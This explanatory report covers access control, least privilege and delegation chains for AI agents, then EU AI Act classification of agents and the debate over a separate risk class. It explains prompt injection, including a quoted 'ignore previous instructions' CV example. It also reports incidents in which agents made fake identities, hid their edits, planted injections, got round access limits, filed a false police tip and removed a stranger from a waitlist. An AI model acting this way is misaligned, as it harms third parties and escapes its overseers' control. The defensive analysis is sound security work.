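# Defence in depth and delegation controls for AI agents that take actions

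## What an AI agent is, and how software decides what it may do

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps, with limited human involvement. A system that looks up an address, writes an email and sends it is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the email for somebody else to send is not. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers give it tools, outside sources of data, memory and a way of planning. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that agents pursue goals nobody has fully specified.

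Permissions matter much more for an AI agent than for a chatbot, because a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad sentence, but a firm owns the goods if its agent places a bad order.

In an invented example, a firm's office manager may read supplier files and the customer database, send email outside the firm, and place orders of up to €50,000. The manager needs 20 laptops and asks an agent to compare the three quotes on file and order the cheapest, for at most €20,000. The agent gives the comparison to a reading agent and the purchase to an ordering agent. Engineers call an agent that divides a task like this an orchestrator, and they call the agents that receive the parts sub-agents. The manager may never learn that the sub-agents exist, since some systems create them during the task.

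### The loop

An agent works by going round a loop. Take the reading agent as it starts on the quotes:

1. Software assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive: the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, and the task.
2. The model processes the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside itself. Here the call names a file-reading tool and the file that holds the first quote.
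3. Software outside the model runs the tool and collects the result, in this case the text of the quote.
4. That software adds the call and its result to the context and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call.

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model responds by calling the shell, the tool that runs typed commands, with a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the call and the printed file to the existing prompt, and queries the model again. An agent could repeat this cycle hundreds of times before it reports back to the user.

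Because the model can only request an action, ordinary software can block the request before it is carried out. A policy gateway is software that checks each tool call against rules before it runs and blocks any call the rules do not allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the moment of the call as its basic unit of analysis because identity, permission and policy all have to be brought together at that point.

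Whether a firm can use that moment depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and several searches can run before the customer's software receives any response. The firm usually has no point in the loop at which to inspect each search. Bolin describes a similar gap in Codex. Its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a command can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

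The loop also mixes text from different sources. By the second pass, the context contains the manager's request and the supplier's words, and the model's next call depends on both.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used an analogy that still applies, in which each thing that needs protection is surrounded by a wall with a guarded door. The guard needs a list of who may enter and a reliable way to identify whoever is at the door. They call the party at the door a principal, meaning the entity that receives permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability. People, agents and services can all be principals.

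In the laptop case, the ordering agent might present a cryptographic key to the firm's purchasing system. The key proves that the request comes from that agent, but not that the agent may spend €20,000 or spend it on laptops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to make every agent a distinct principal with its own keys. If the firm instead took the easier route and let all three agents use the manager's login, the purchasing system would treat their requests as the manager's, apply the manager's €50,000 limit, and write the manager's name in the log.

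Surapani and colleagues rank the principals in five layers: the human user, the operator that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tools or services. The operator can forbid things that the user asks for. The firm, as operator, might rule out unapproved suppliers even if the manager wants to use one.

Ordinary access control handles much of this well, but *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lists three assumptions behind it: a human acts, somebody delegates explicitly, and the permissions stay fixed. All three fail in the laptop example. The ordering agent isn't human, the manager never chose it, and what an agent can safely do changes during the session. An agent with all the manager's permissions may read the customer database and email people outside the firm, so it can leak the database by reading it and then emailing the contents, without breaking any single rule.

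The office manager can do exactly the same thing, and firms have lived with this for decades, but permissions were never the only restraint on the manager. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that contracts, ignorance and barbed wire fences also provide some of the protection. A manager has a contract, a reputation and some sense of what the job is for. An agent that may act on any sufficiently persuasive text in its context offers much weaker assurance of that kind, so firms have to rely more on permissions.

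The problem is older than it looks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In a later blog post, NIST said that many of the difficulties are the same ones that have plagued identity management for decades. NIST is still developing its official advice, and Booth (2026) continued its series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

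Stale permissions are an old security problem that recurs in AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system should check every access to every object, a principle they named complete mediation, and they distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that is granted broad access at start-up, after which the system keeps relying on that decision. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component can then reach sensitive account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request afresh would have helped here, but not against the leak of the customer database, where each request is acceptable on its own.

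### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving each principal only the permissions its task requires. The idea grew out of Multics, an early multi-user computer system. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer listed five design principles from that project in 1974 and expanded the article with Schroeder a year later. The 1975 version has eight principles, including least privilege, which says that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that the rule limits the damage from errors, though it doesn't prevent them, and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

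A calendar bot breaks the rule of least privilege if it can see everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. So would a reading agent with the manager's login, because comparing three quotes takes only three files, not the customer database, email or the power to order. The ordering agent needs only to place one order of at most €20,000. In security engineering, a principal's blast radius is the most damage it could do if compromised or mistaken. Least privilege shrinks the ordering agent's blast radius from a €50,000 order and a leaked customer database to a bad €20,000 order.

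This is hard in practice because an agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody knows beforehand exactly which permissions it will need. People are tempted to grant broad permissions to avoid interruptions.

Spare permissions are a risk because someone else can use them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, provided customers with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in its home directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output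 overwrote the billing records.

By Hardy's account, the compiler was written correctly and became wrong only when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. It then held authority from both the customer and the company, and could not specify which one it was using. This made it a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone induces to use its own permissions on behalf of a party that lacks them. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and so could not have chosen the billing records, for which customers had no token.

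An agent with the manager's login is in the same position as the compiler, because one party gives it a task, its permissions are wider than the task requires, and a supplier can write text that it will read.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

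Older software is vulnerable to a similar attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model makes no internal distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or piece of text. Training the model and marking outside text make an attack harder. Lists of banned phrases do little, since an attacker can always rephrase. Better design could have fixed Hardy's compiler, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy.

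If the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction, it makes sense to limit what the model can do next. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier may not read the firm's customer database, so neither may an agent that has just opened a supplier's quote. This is the best argument for splitting the laptop job in two. If a hidden line in a quote tells the reading agent to email the customer list to someone, the agent cannot comply because it has access to neither the list nor email.

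Muruaga goes further and treats the harm from prompt injection as depending on what an agent has authority to do, as well as on how well the model resists. This is convincing for stolen data but less so for bad decisions. The hidden text might instead persuade the reading agent to report that the most expensive of the three laptops is the cheapest. The orchestrator would then pass on the report and the ordering agent would place a €19,900 order, without either exceeding its permissions. Muruaga concedes that the proposed controls limit the authority an agent can use and the ways it can combine actions, but don't ensure that a permitted action is the right one.

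Defence in depth means using several overlapping safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. If a filter misses the hidden line about the customer list, the reading agent still has no email tool. If a careless administrator has given it one, along with access to the database, the policy gateway can still refuse to send anything to an unknown address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and separate agents for separate functions.

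### Performing, approving and passing on

The authority of an agent that works with others involves three separate questions: what it may perform, what it may approve, and what it may pass on. Here is one reasonable set of answers for the laptop purchase.

| Principal | May perform | May approve | May pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Anything within the manager's own permissions | An order above €20,000, up to €50,000 | The laptop task, with its €20,000 limit |
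| Orchestrator | Dividing the task and collecting results | Nothing | Reading the three quotes; placing one order of at most €20,000 |
| Reading agent | Reading the three quotes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ordering agent | Placing one order of at most €20,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

If all three quotes are above €20,000, the ordering agent can't buy the laptops or grant itself an exception. It has to stop until the manager, who may spend up to €50,000, agrees. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this arrangement to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open it. Requiring approval offers little protection if the agent decides when to ask for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore leave designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval.

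Passing authority on is the easiest of the three to overlook. The ordering agent may place an order, but that doesn't necessarily mean it may pass that power to a payment agent it chooses. Saltzer and Schroeder used a separate word, propagation, for when a principal with access authorises another. In their example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file means checking O'Hara's own permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may read the file, and whether O'Hara can change who may change that. When agents create other agents, somebody has to make these checks at every link of the delegation chain, the ordered list of principals through which authority passed, and make sure that authority only shrinks along the way.

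## How the law classifies AI agents now

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, which it judges mostly by what a system is for. An agent's permissions therefore have very little effect on its legal class. The laptop agent falls into the same class whether it holds the office manager's login or can only place one €20,000 order.

The most important class here is the high-risk system, whose use brings strict duties before and after its sale. Most of those duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives companies a checklist for classifying their systems. A company determines, in order, whether it has an AI system, what the system's intended purpose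 is, whether product-safety law covers it, whether its use is on a list of sensitive uses, whether an exemption applies, and whether the system was on the market before the rules began.

### An AI system with an intended purpose

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every part of this definition. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval before each step and one that never asks, and an agent that can place an order influences its environment.

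The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission confirms this in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its help desk for the Act, and argues that the existing definitions cover them. An agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission says it can't be much more precise because people use the word "agent" for quite different things, and it calls its views on agents preliminary. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers left agents out deliberately, because a definition based on function doesn't need rewriting each time developers change how they build their systems.

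Some rules in the EU AI Act apply to agents of every class. The Act bans systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and since 2 August 2026 its transparency rules have covered systems that interact with people or generate content. The transparency rules apply even to an agent with a fairly harmless purpose, such as buying laptops, if its provider intends it to email salespeople about delivery.

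Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if these materials present a system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system is high-risk. For example, a provider whose brochure shows the agent ranking CVs couldn't avoid the classification by ruling out recruitment in its terms of service.

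This could matter more for agents than any passage in the draft that mentions them by name. On this reading, a vendor that sells one agent for all kinds of office work would be selling a high-risk system, even to a customer who only uses it to buy laptops.

A deployer can change a system's purpose too. Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm that changes the purpose of a system from the harmless one it was sold for to a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties. It isn't clear how small a change is enough. Suppose a vendor sells an agent strictly for purchasing, and an office manager uses it once to rank 40 job applications. The manager's firm may or may not have modified the agent's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

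All of this rests on draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May. The Act had given the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines. The Commission's checklist still referred to "draft Guidelines" in September, and it appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even a final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

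### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page), an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One applies to products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale.

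Agents that do office work will rarely enter the class this way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Automation or convenience alone doesn't count. An agent that books a lift's annual service doesn't have a safety function just because it deals with a lift.

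Agents are more likely to be classed as high-risk through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system's purpose has to match a listed use, not just fall within one of these areas. Sending email, changing databases and spending money are not listed uses, so an agent can do all three without being classed as high-risk. The Commission can add uses. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission, in a recent review, flagged tenant screening, debt collection and AI companions, among others, as possible additions to the high-risk and prohibited categories. These, too, are mostly descriptions of what a system is for.

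A provider can exempt a system that has a listed use if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that comes later

A system that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores them would not. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Providers assess their own systems, but they must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

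Adding a human to the process doesn't lower an agent's class. The European Commission reasons in the draft that human involvement can't change what a system is for, although it may help to show that the system's task is preparatory. By the same reasoning, removing every human check from an agent doesn't raise its class. Nannini and colleagues note that other scholars already see a tension between the Act's fixed categories and systems that adapt and delegate.

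Dividing a high-risk job among several agents may make it safer, as with the laptops, but it doesn't change the legal class. The draft treats linked systems that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and it names agentic systems as an example. A sub-agent that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

The draft isn't quite consistent about how far this rule goes. One paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever their purpose. Elsewhere the draft applies the rule only where the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and keeps the exemption for procedural parts that are separable and don't feed into the decision. The Commission probably means the narrower version. The broader paragraph refers to another paragraph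 for its explanation, but the paragraph with that number is about something else.

### The same software, screening applicants and buying laptops

Suppose a vendor sells the same agent software as two products, each with instructions and sales materials that clearly limit its use. The recruitment agent reads 40 job applications, ranks them, and emails interview invitations to the top five candidates. The purchasing agent reads three quotes and orders the cheapest laptops, spending at most €20,000. Both agents read files, rank what they find, and act on the ranking.

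| Question | Screening applicants | Buying laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| What is it for? | Choosing people to interview | Comparing quotes and placing an order |
| Does it fall under the product-safety route? | No | No |
| Does Annex III list the use? | Yes, under employment | No |
| Does an exemption apply? | No, because it evaluates candidates | It doesn't need one |
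| Is it high-risk? | Yes | No |

The employment entry covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and both terms have a broad meaning under the draft. A ranking counts if it appreciably influences the process, even if it doesn't decide who gets the job, so the recruitment agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter could overrule it. If one of the vendor's sub-agents only converted CVs into a standard format, that work might count as preparatory on its own. But because its output would feed the ranking, the sub-agent would be part of the high-risk system.

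A footnote in the draft covers a case very close to the laptop purchase. A system for evaluating tender offers isn't high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, as long as it judges the offer and not the person. If one of the three quotes came from a sole trader and the agent marked that trader down as unreliable because of some online reviews, the footnote might no longer apply.

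This classification doesn't depend on how much damage the purchasing agent could do. With the manager's login, it could place a €50,000 order or leak the customer database and still not be high-risk. Other laws cover some of that damage, such as data-protection law for the leak. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine kinds and list the laws likely to apply to each. For agents that process invoices and trigger payments, they list data-protection law, adding the high-risk rules only if the agent assesses creditworthiness. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

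### What high-risk status requires, and from when

The provider of the recruitment agent will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data and keep technical documentation. The agent has to log what it does, allow for human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider must also give deployers enough information to use the agent properly. Lewis Silkin puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

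Several of these duties are harder to meet for an agent than for software that only produces a score. Nannini and colleagues note that oversight has to work across many steps that no person approves individually. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results over others, could produce agents that evade oversight. On security, they argue for enforcing minimal privileges for an agent outside the generative model, where a policy gateway works.

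These duties don't apply yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation attributes the extra burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

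A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

Under the Act, systems on the market before the relevant cut-off date come under the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that keeps replacing the model inside its agent may not be able to rely on the transitional rule for long.

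### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour changes during use in ways that cannot be traced ("untraceable behavioral drift").

An agent's behaviour can change without anyone editing its code, because it may accumulate memories and adjust to feedback. For example, the recruitment agent might keep notes on which candidates the recruiters liked, and after six months rank people with career gaps much lower than it did at first. The Act doesn't forbid such changes outright, since its definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment. But it distinguishes adaptation that the provider planned for from a substantial modification, which is a later change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's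 purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

The provider must therefore be able to tell which of the two has happened. Good logs and regular tests let it compare today's agent with the one it assessed and see that career gaps now count for more. It also needs them to show that it had planned for the change, or that its original findings about accuracy and bias still hold.

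On this argument, drift alone doesn't put an agent in breach; the drift also has to be "untraceable". A provider could limit the problem by clearing the agent's memory between hiring rounds or repeating the original tests every month. The conclusion is the researchers' reading of the law, and no court ruling supports it. They published in April 2026, before the Commission's draft guidelines came out and while most of the relevant standards were still working drafts. Even so, it's hard to see how a provider could vouch for behaviour that it can't reconstruct. The purchasing agent could drift just as far without raising this problem, because nobody had to assess it as a high-risk system.

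### The model underneath

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that companies build on them, and its rules for these models have applied since August 2025. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If a vendor builds its purchasing agent on another company's model, the vendor is responsible for the agent and the other company has duties for the model.

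The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or if the Commission designates it. According to the Commission's help-desk entry, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation. These properties can therefore bring stricter duties for the model's developer, even though they don't put an agent in the high-risk class under Article 6.

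Developers of such models must manage the risks, including those from autonomous capabilities and from use in agents. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. These duties help with dangers that come from the model itself, but a developer cannot know, for example, that a firm gave its purchasing agent the manager's login.

### Frameworks for agents elsewhere

Singapore has guidance written specifically for agents, but compliance is voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, describes the framework as the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls,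 and enabling users to take responsibility. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Singapore's framework covers every organisation that deploys agents there, whether the agents buy laptops or recruit staff. It includes advice on limiting what a purchasing agent can do, while the EU's high-risk duties don't apply to that agent. But the framework is only advice, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent in the EU will face fines if it ignores its duties. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners and NIST's work on agent identity are closer to Singapore's approach, since they deal with how to secure agents and don't assign them to a legal class.

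## Whether agents that act need a high-risk class of their own

The AI Act's high-risk class takes no account of how much authority a firm gives its agent, and some scholars think this is a serious gap. Their argument depends partly on whether systems that act cause harm in ways that purely advisory systems do not. Several incidents from the summer of 2026 are relevant to that question.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks

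The most serious of these incidents happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It worked on a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems, but had open internet access so that it could download tools. AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks.

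In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that targeted real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to strangers and attempted prompt injection by planting hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to pick up. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

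Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but nobody had forbidden it either, because AISI hadn't thought that necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, which might explain much of its behaviour. In others, it behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounts for most of this. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44 runs. These percentages are less precise than they look because the runs weren't independent. An agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, and most of the 19 actions belong to a single line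 of activity by one agent. AISI also can't say how far the agents believed they were still in a fictional scenario.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) look more like office work. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a payment, and got around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal.

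Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in the tip form on a page about the case, indicating that it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, opening accounts, logging in, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but not from filling in forms. An employee given the same list would probably have understood not to invent evidence about a murder. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it marked as spam, and no investigator had seen it.

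The third case comes from ordinary use. The Australian Computer Society's article *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes a man, "Andrew", who used the software OpenClaw as a personal assistant. He asked it to book his morning gym classes, and it booked them months in advance, which the gym's system doesn't normally allow. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The assistant removed another customer from the list and reported that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

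Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, while ACS reports that he asked whether it could. The difference matters because a chatbot that misreads a question as a request gives an unhelpful answer, whereas Andrew's assistant made a stranger lose a place in the queue.

It's hard to tell from these cases how often agents behave this way. Earlier in the year, Anthropic found that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems in four incidents during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. An earlier, smaller search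 missed one of the four incidents.

None of the tasks in these cases appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The agents were solving a security puzzle, trying out web pages and booking a gym class. This is good evidence that an agent's purpose can be a poor guide to what it will do. It is weaker evidence for a new class of regulated product, because the AISI and Philadelphia cases both happened in tests, and high-risk duties mainly concern systems that companies sell or put into service. The gym assistant was in ordinary use, but the known damage was a lost place on a waiting list.

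### The case for a separate class

In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, Faroldi (2026) argues that the Act's approach to risk fails in principle for agents. Product-style risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and some idea of how likely and severe each harm is. A coffee machine has all of these, but Faroldi argues that a general agent has none, and that better data or more careful testing wouldn't help.

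People value a general agent because it does whatever they need. Its provider could declare its purpose as "helping users", but that description is too broad for anyone to identify risks from it, and any narrower one would be wrong.

The European Commission's draft guidelines partly answer this, because they treat an all-purpose system as high-risk by default. On the Commission's reading, then, the Act does cover general agents, and may well cover too many of them. Faroldi's point still applies in another form, because the provider of such a system must assess the risks of every use its customers might think of. But a provider can still avoid the high-risk class by consistently limiting its sales materials and instructions to, say, office purchasing, however much authority its customers give the agent.

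An agent can also move between uses without anyone modifying it. A manager who bought an agent for purchasing can ask it to rank job applicants. A chatbot has the same flexibility, but an agent can complete the new task by reading the applications and emailing the top-ranked applicants. It may combine permitted steps in an order that no developer anticipated. Faroldi calls this compositional capability, and concludes that the range of possible misuse is open-ended because the agent itself can discover new combinations.

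An agent that sends an email or changes a file alters the situation in which any later harm occurs, so the severity of that harm depends partly on what the agent chooses to do. A provider can estimate the harm from a wrong credit score by looking at how lenders use credit scores, but it has no similar way to estimate the harm from an agent with the manager's login, which might do anything from paying slightly too much for laptops to emailing the customer database to a supplier.

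This seems right for an agent with broad permissions, but much less so for one with narrow permissions. Even if an agent chooses its own actions, narrow permissions limit the damage it can do, as the €20,000 limit does for the ordering agent. AISI's agents had access to the open internet, where there is no comparable limit. Faroldi accepts something close to this distinction, and thinks a revised form of conventional risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed settings.

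Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Regulating AI Agents*, from a closer reading of the Act. They argue that it rests on three tacit assumptions: that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly among the companies involved. Agents strain all three. For instance, the company that trains the model, the vendor that builds the agent and the firm that uses it each know things the others need, and Gardhouse and colleagues think agents make this problem worse.

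Their opening example resembles the laptop purchase. Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine and told it to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

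Running a vending machine isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Gardhouse and colleagues call the losses trivial. They worry more about the pattern of an agent handling some tasks competently and failing unpredictably at others. They argue that the Act's proxies for performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) don't fit systems like this very well. Accuracy, for example, is harder to define for a month of running a shop than for a program that sorts photographs.

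This is a strong case that the Act handles agents badly, but neither work offers a new high-risk class as the remedy. Faroldi wants the EU to study whether the Act's risk-management duties can work for agents already on the market, and to develop a separate method of risk assessment for them. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rules that focus on individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise once people deploy agents. A new high-risk class would still focus on individual systems, so it would have the same weakness.

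Faroldi goes much further for the most general agents and proposes treating them less like products and more like people. The law gives people obligations and holds them to account, rather than assigning them an intended purpose and listing their foreseeable misuses. Faroldi thinks sufficiently general agents could come under similar rules, because their behaviour is too varied for physical constraints alone to control, their internal states are opaque, and they can respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed".

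The design depends heavily on that last condition. Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle isn't yet responding to the reason for it. Faroldi acknowledges that the design is technically demanding, and for now it offers little help to a regulator dealing with agents already on sale.

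### The case against

The simplest objection to a new class is that the law already covers agents. Besides the Act's rules for systems and models, data-protection law applies if the laptop agent leaks the customer database, and contract law applies if it orders the wrong laptops. Gardhouse and colleagues list agency law, tort and labour law among the other relevant fields.

Faroldi partly answers the argument about model developers' duties. The EU's code of practice for those developers recognises dangers such as loss of control, but many of its remedies filter what goes into a model and what comes out. An agent can do harm through a long series of actions that each look innocent, and a filter might pass every one of them. This is a reason to improve the code, as Faroldi recommends, but it doesn't by itself show that the EU needs another high-risk class.

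A class based on design would also cover some systems that can do little harm and miss some that can do a lot. Suppose the EU classed every AI system that acts through tools as high-risk. An agent that reads the office calendar and books a meeting room would need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight of the kind required for software that screens job applicants. An ordinary script that pays every invoice in a folder could send €50,000 to a fraudster, but it would fall outside the class because it contains no AI model. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would also fall outside it because it takes no action.

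Vendors could also redesign their products to avoid the class. If it covered only agents that act without approval, a vendor could add a confirmation button that users soon learn to press without reading. The Commission's draft gives vendors no such incentive, since adding a human to the process doesn't lower a system's class.

The third objection comes from security practice. In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, because they see AI security as part of ordinary cyber security. This approach is practical, since a firm that already manages accounts, permissions and logs can extend them to an agent. If the firm sets up a separate process for AI, the people who run it may not know that the agent is using the manager's login.

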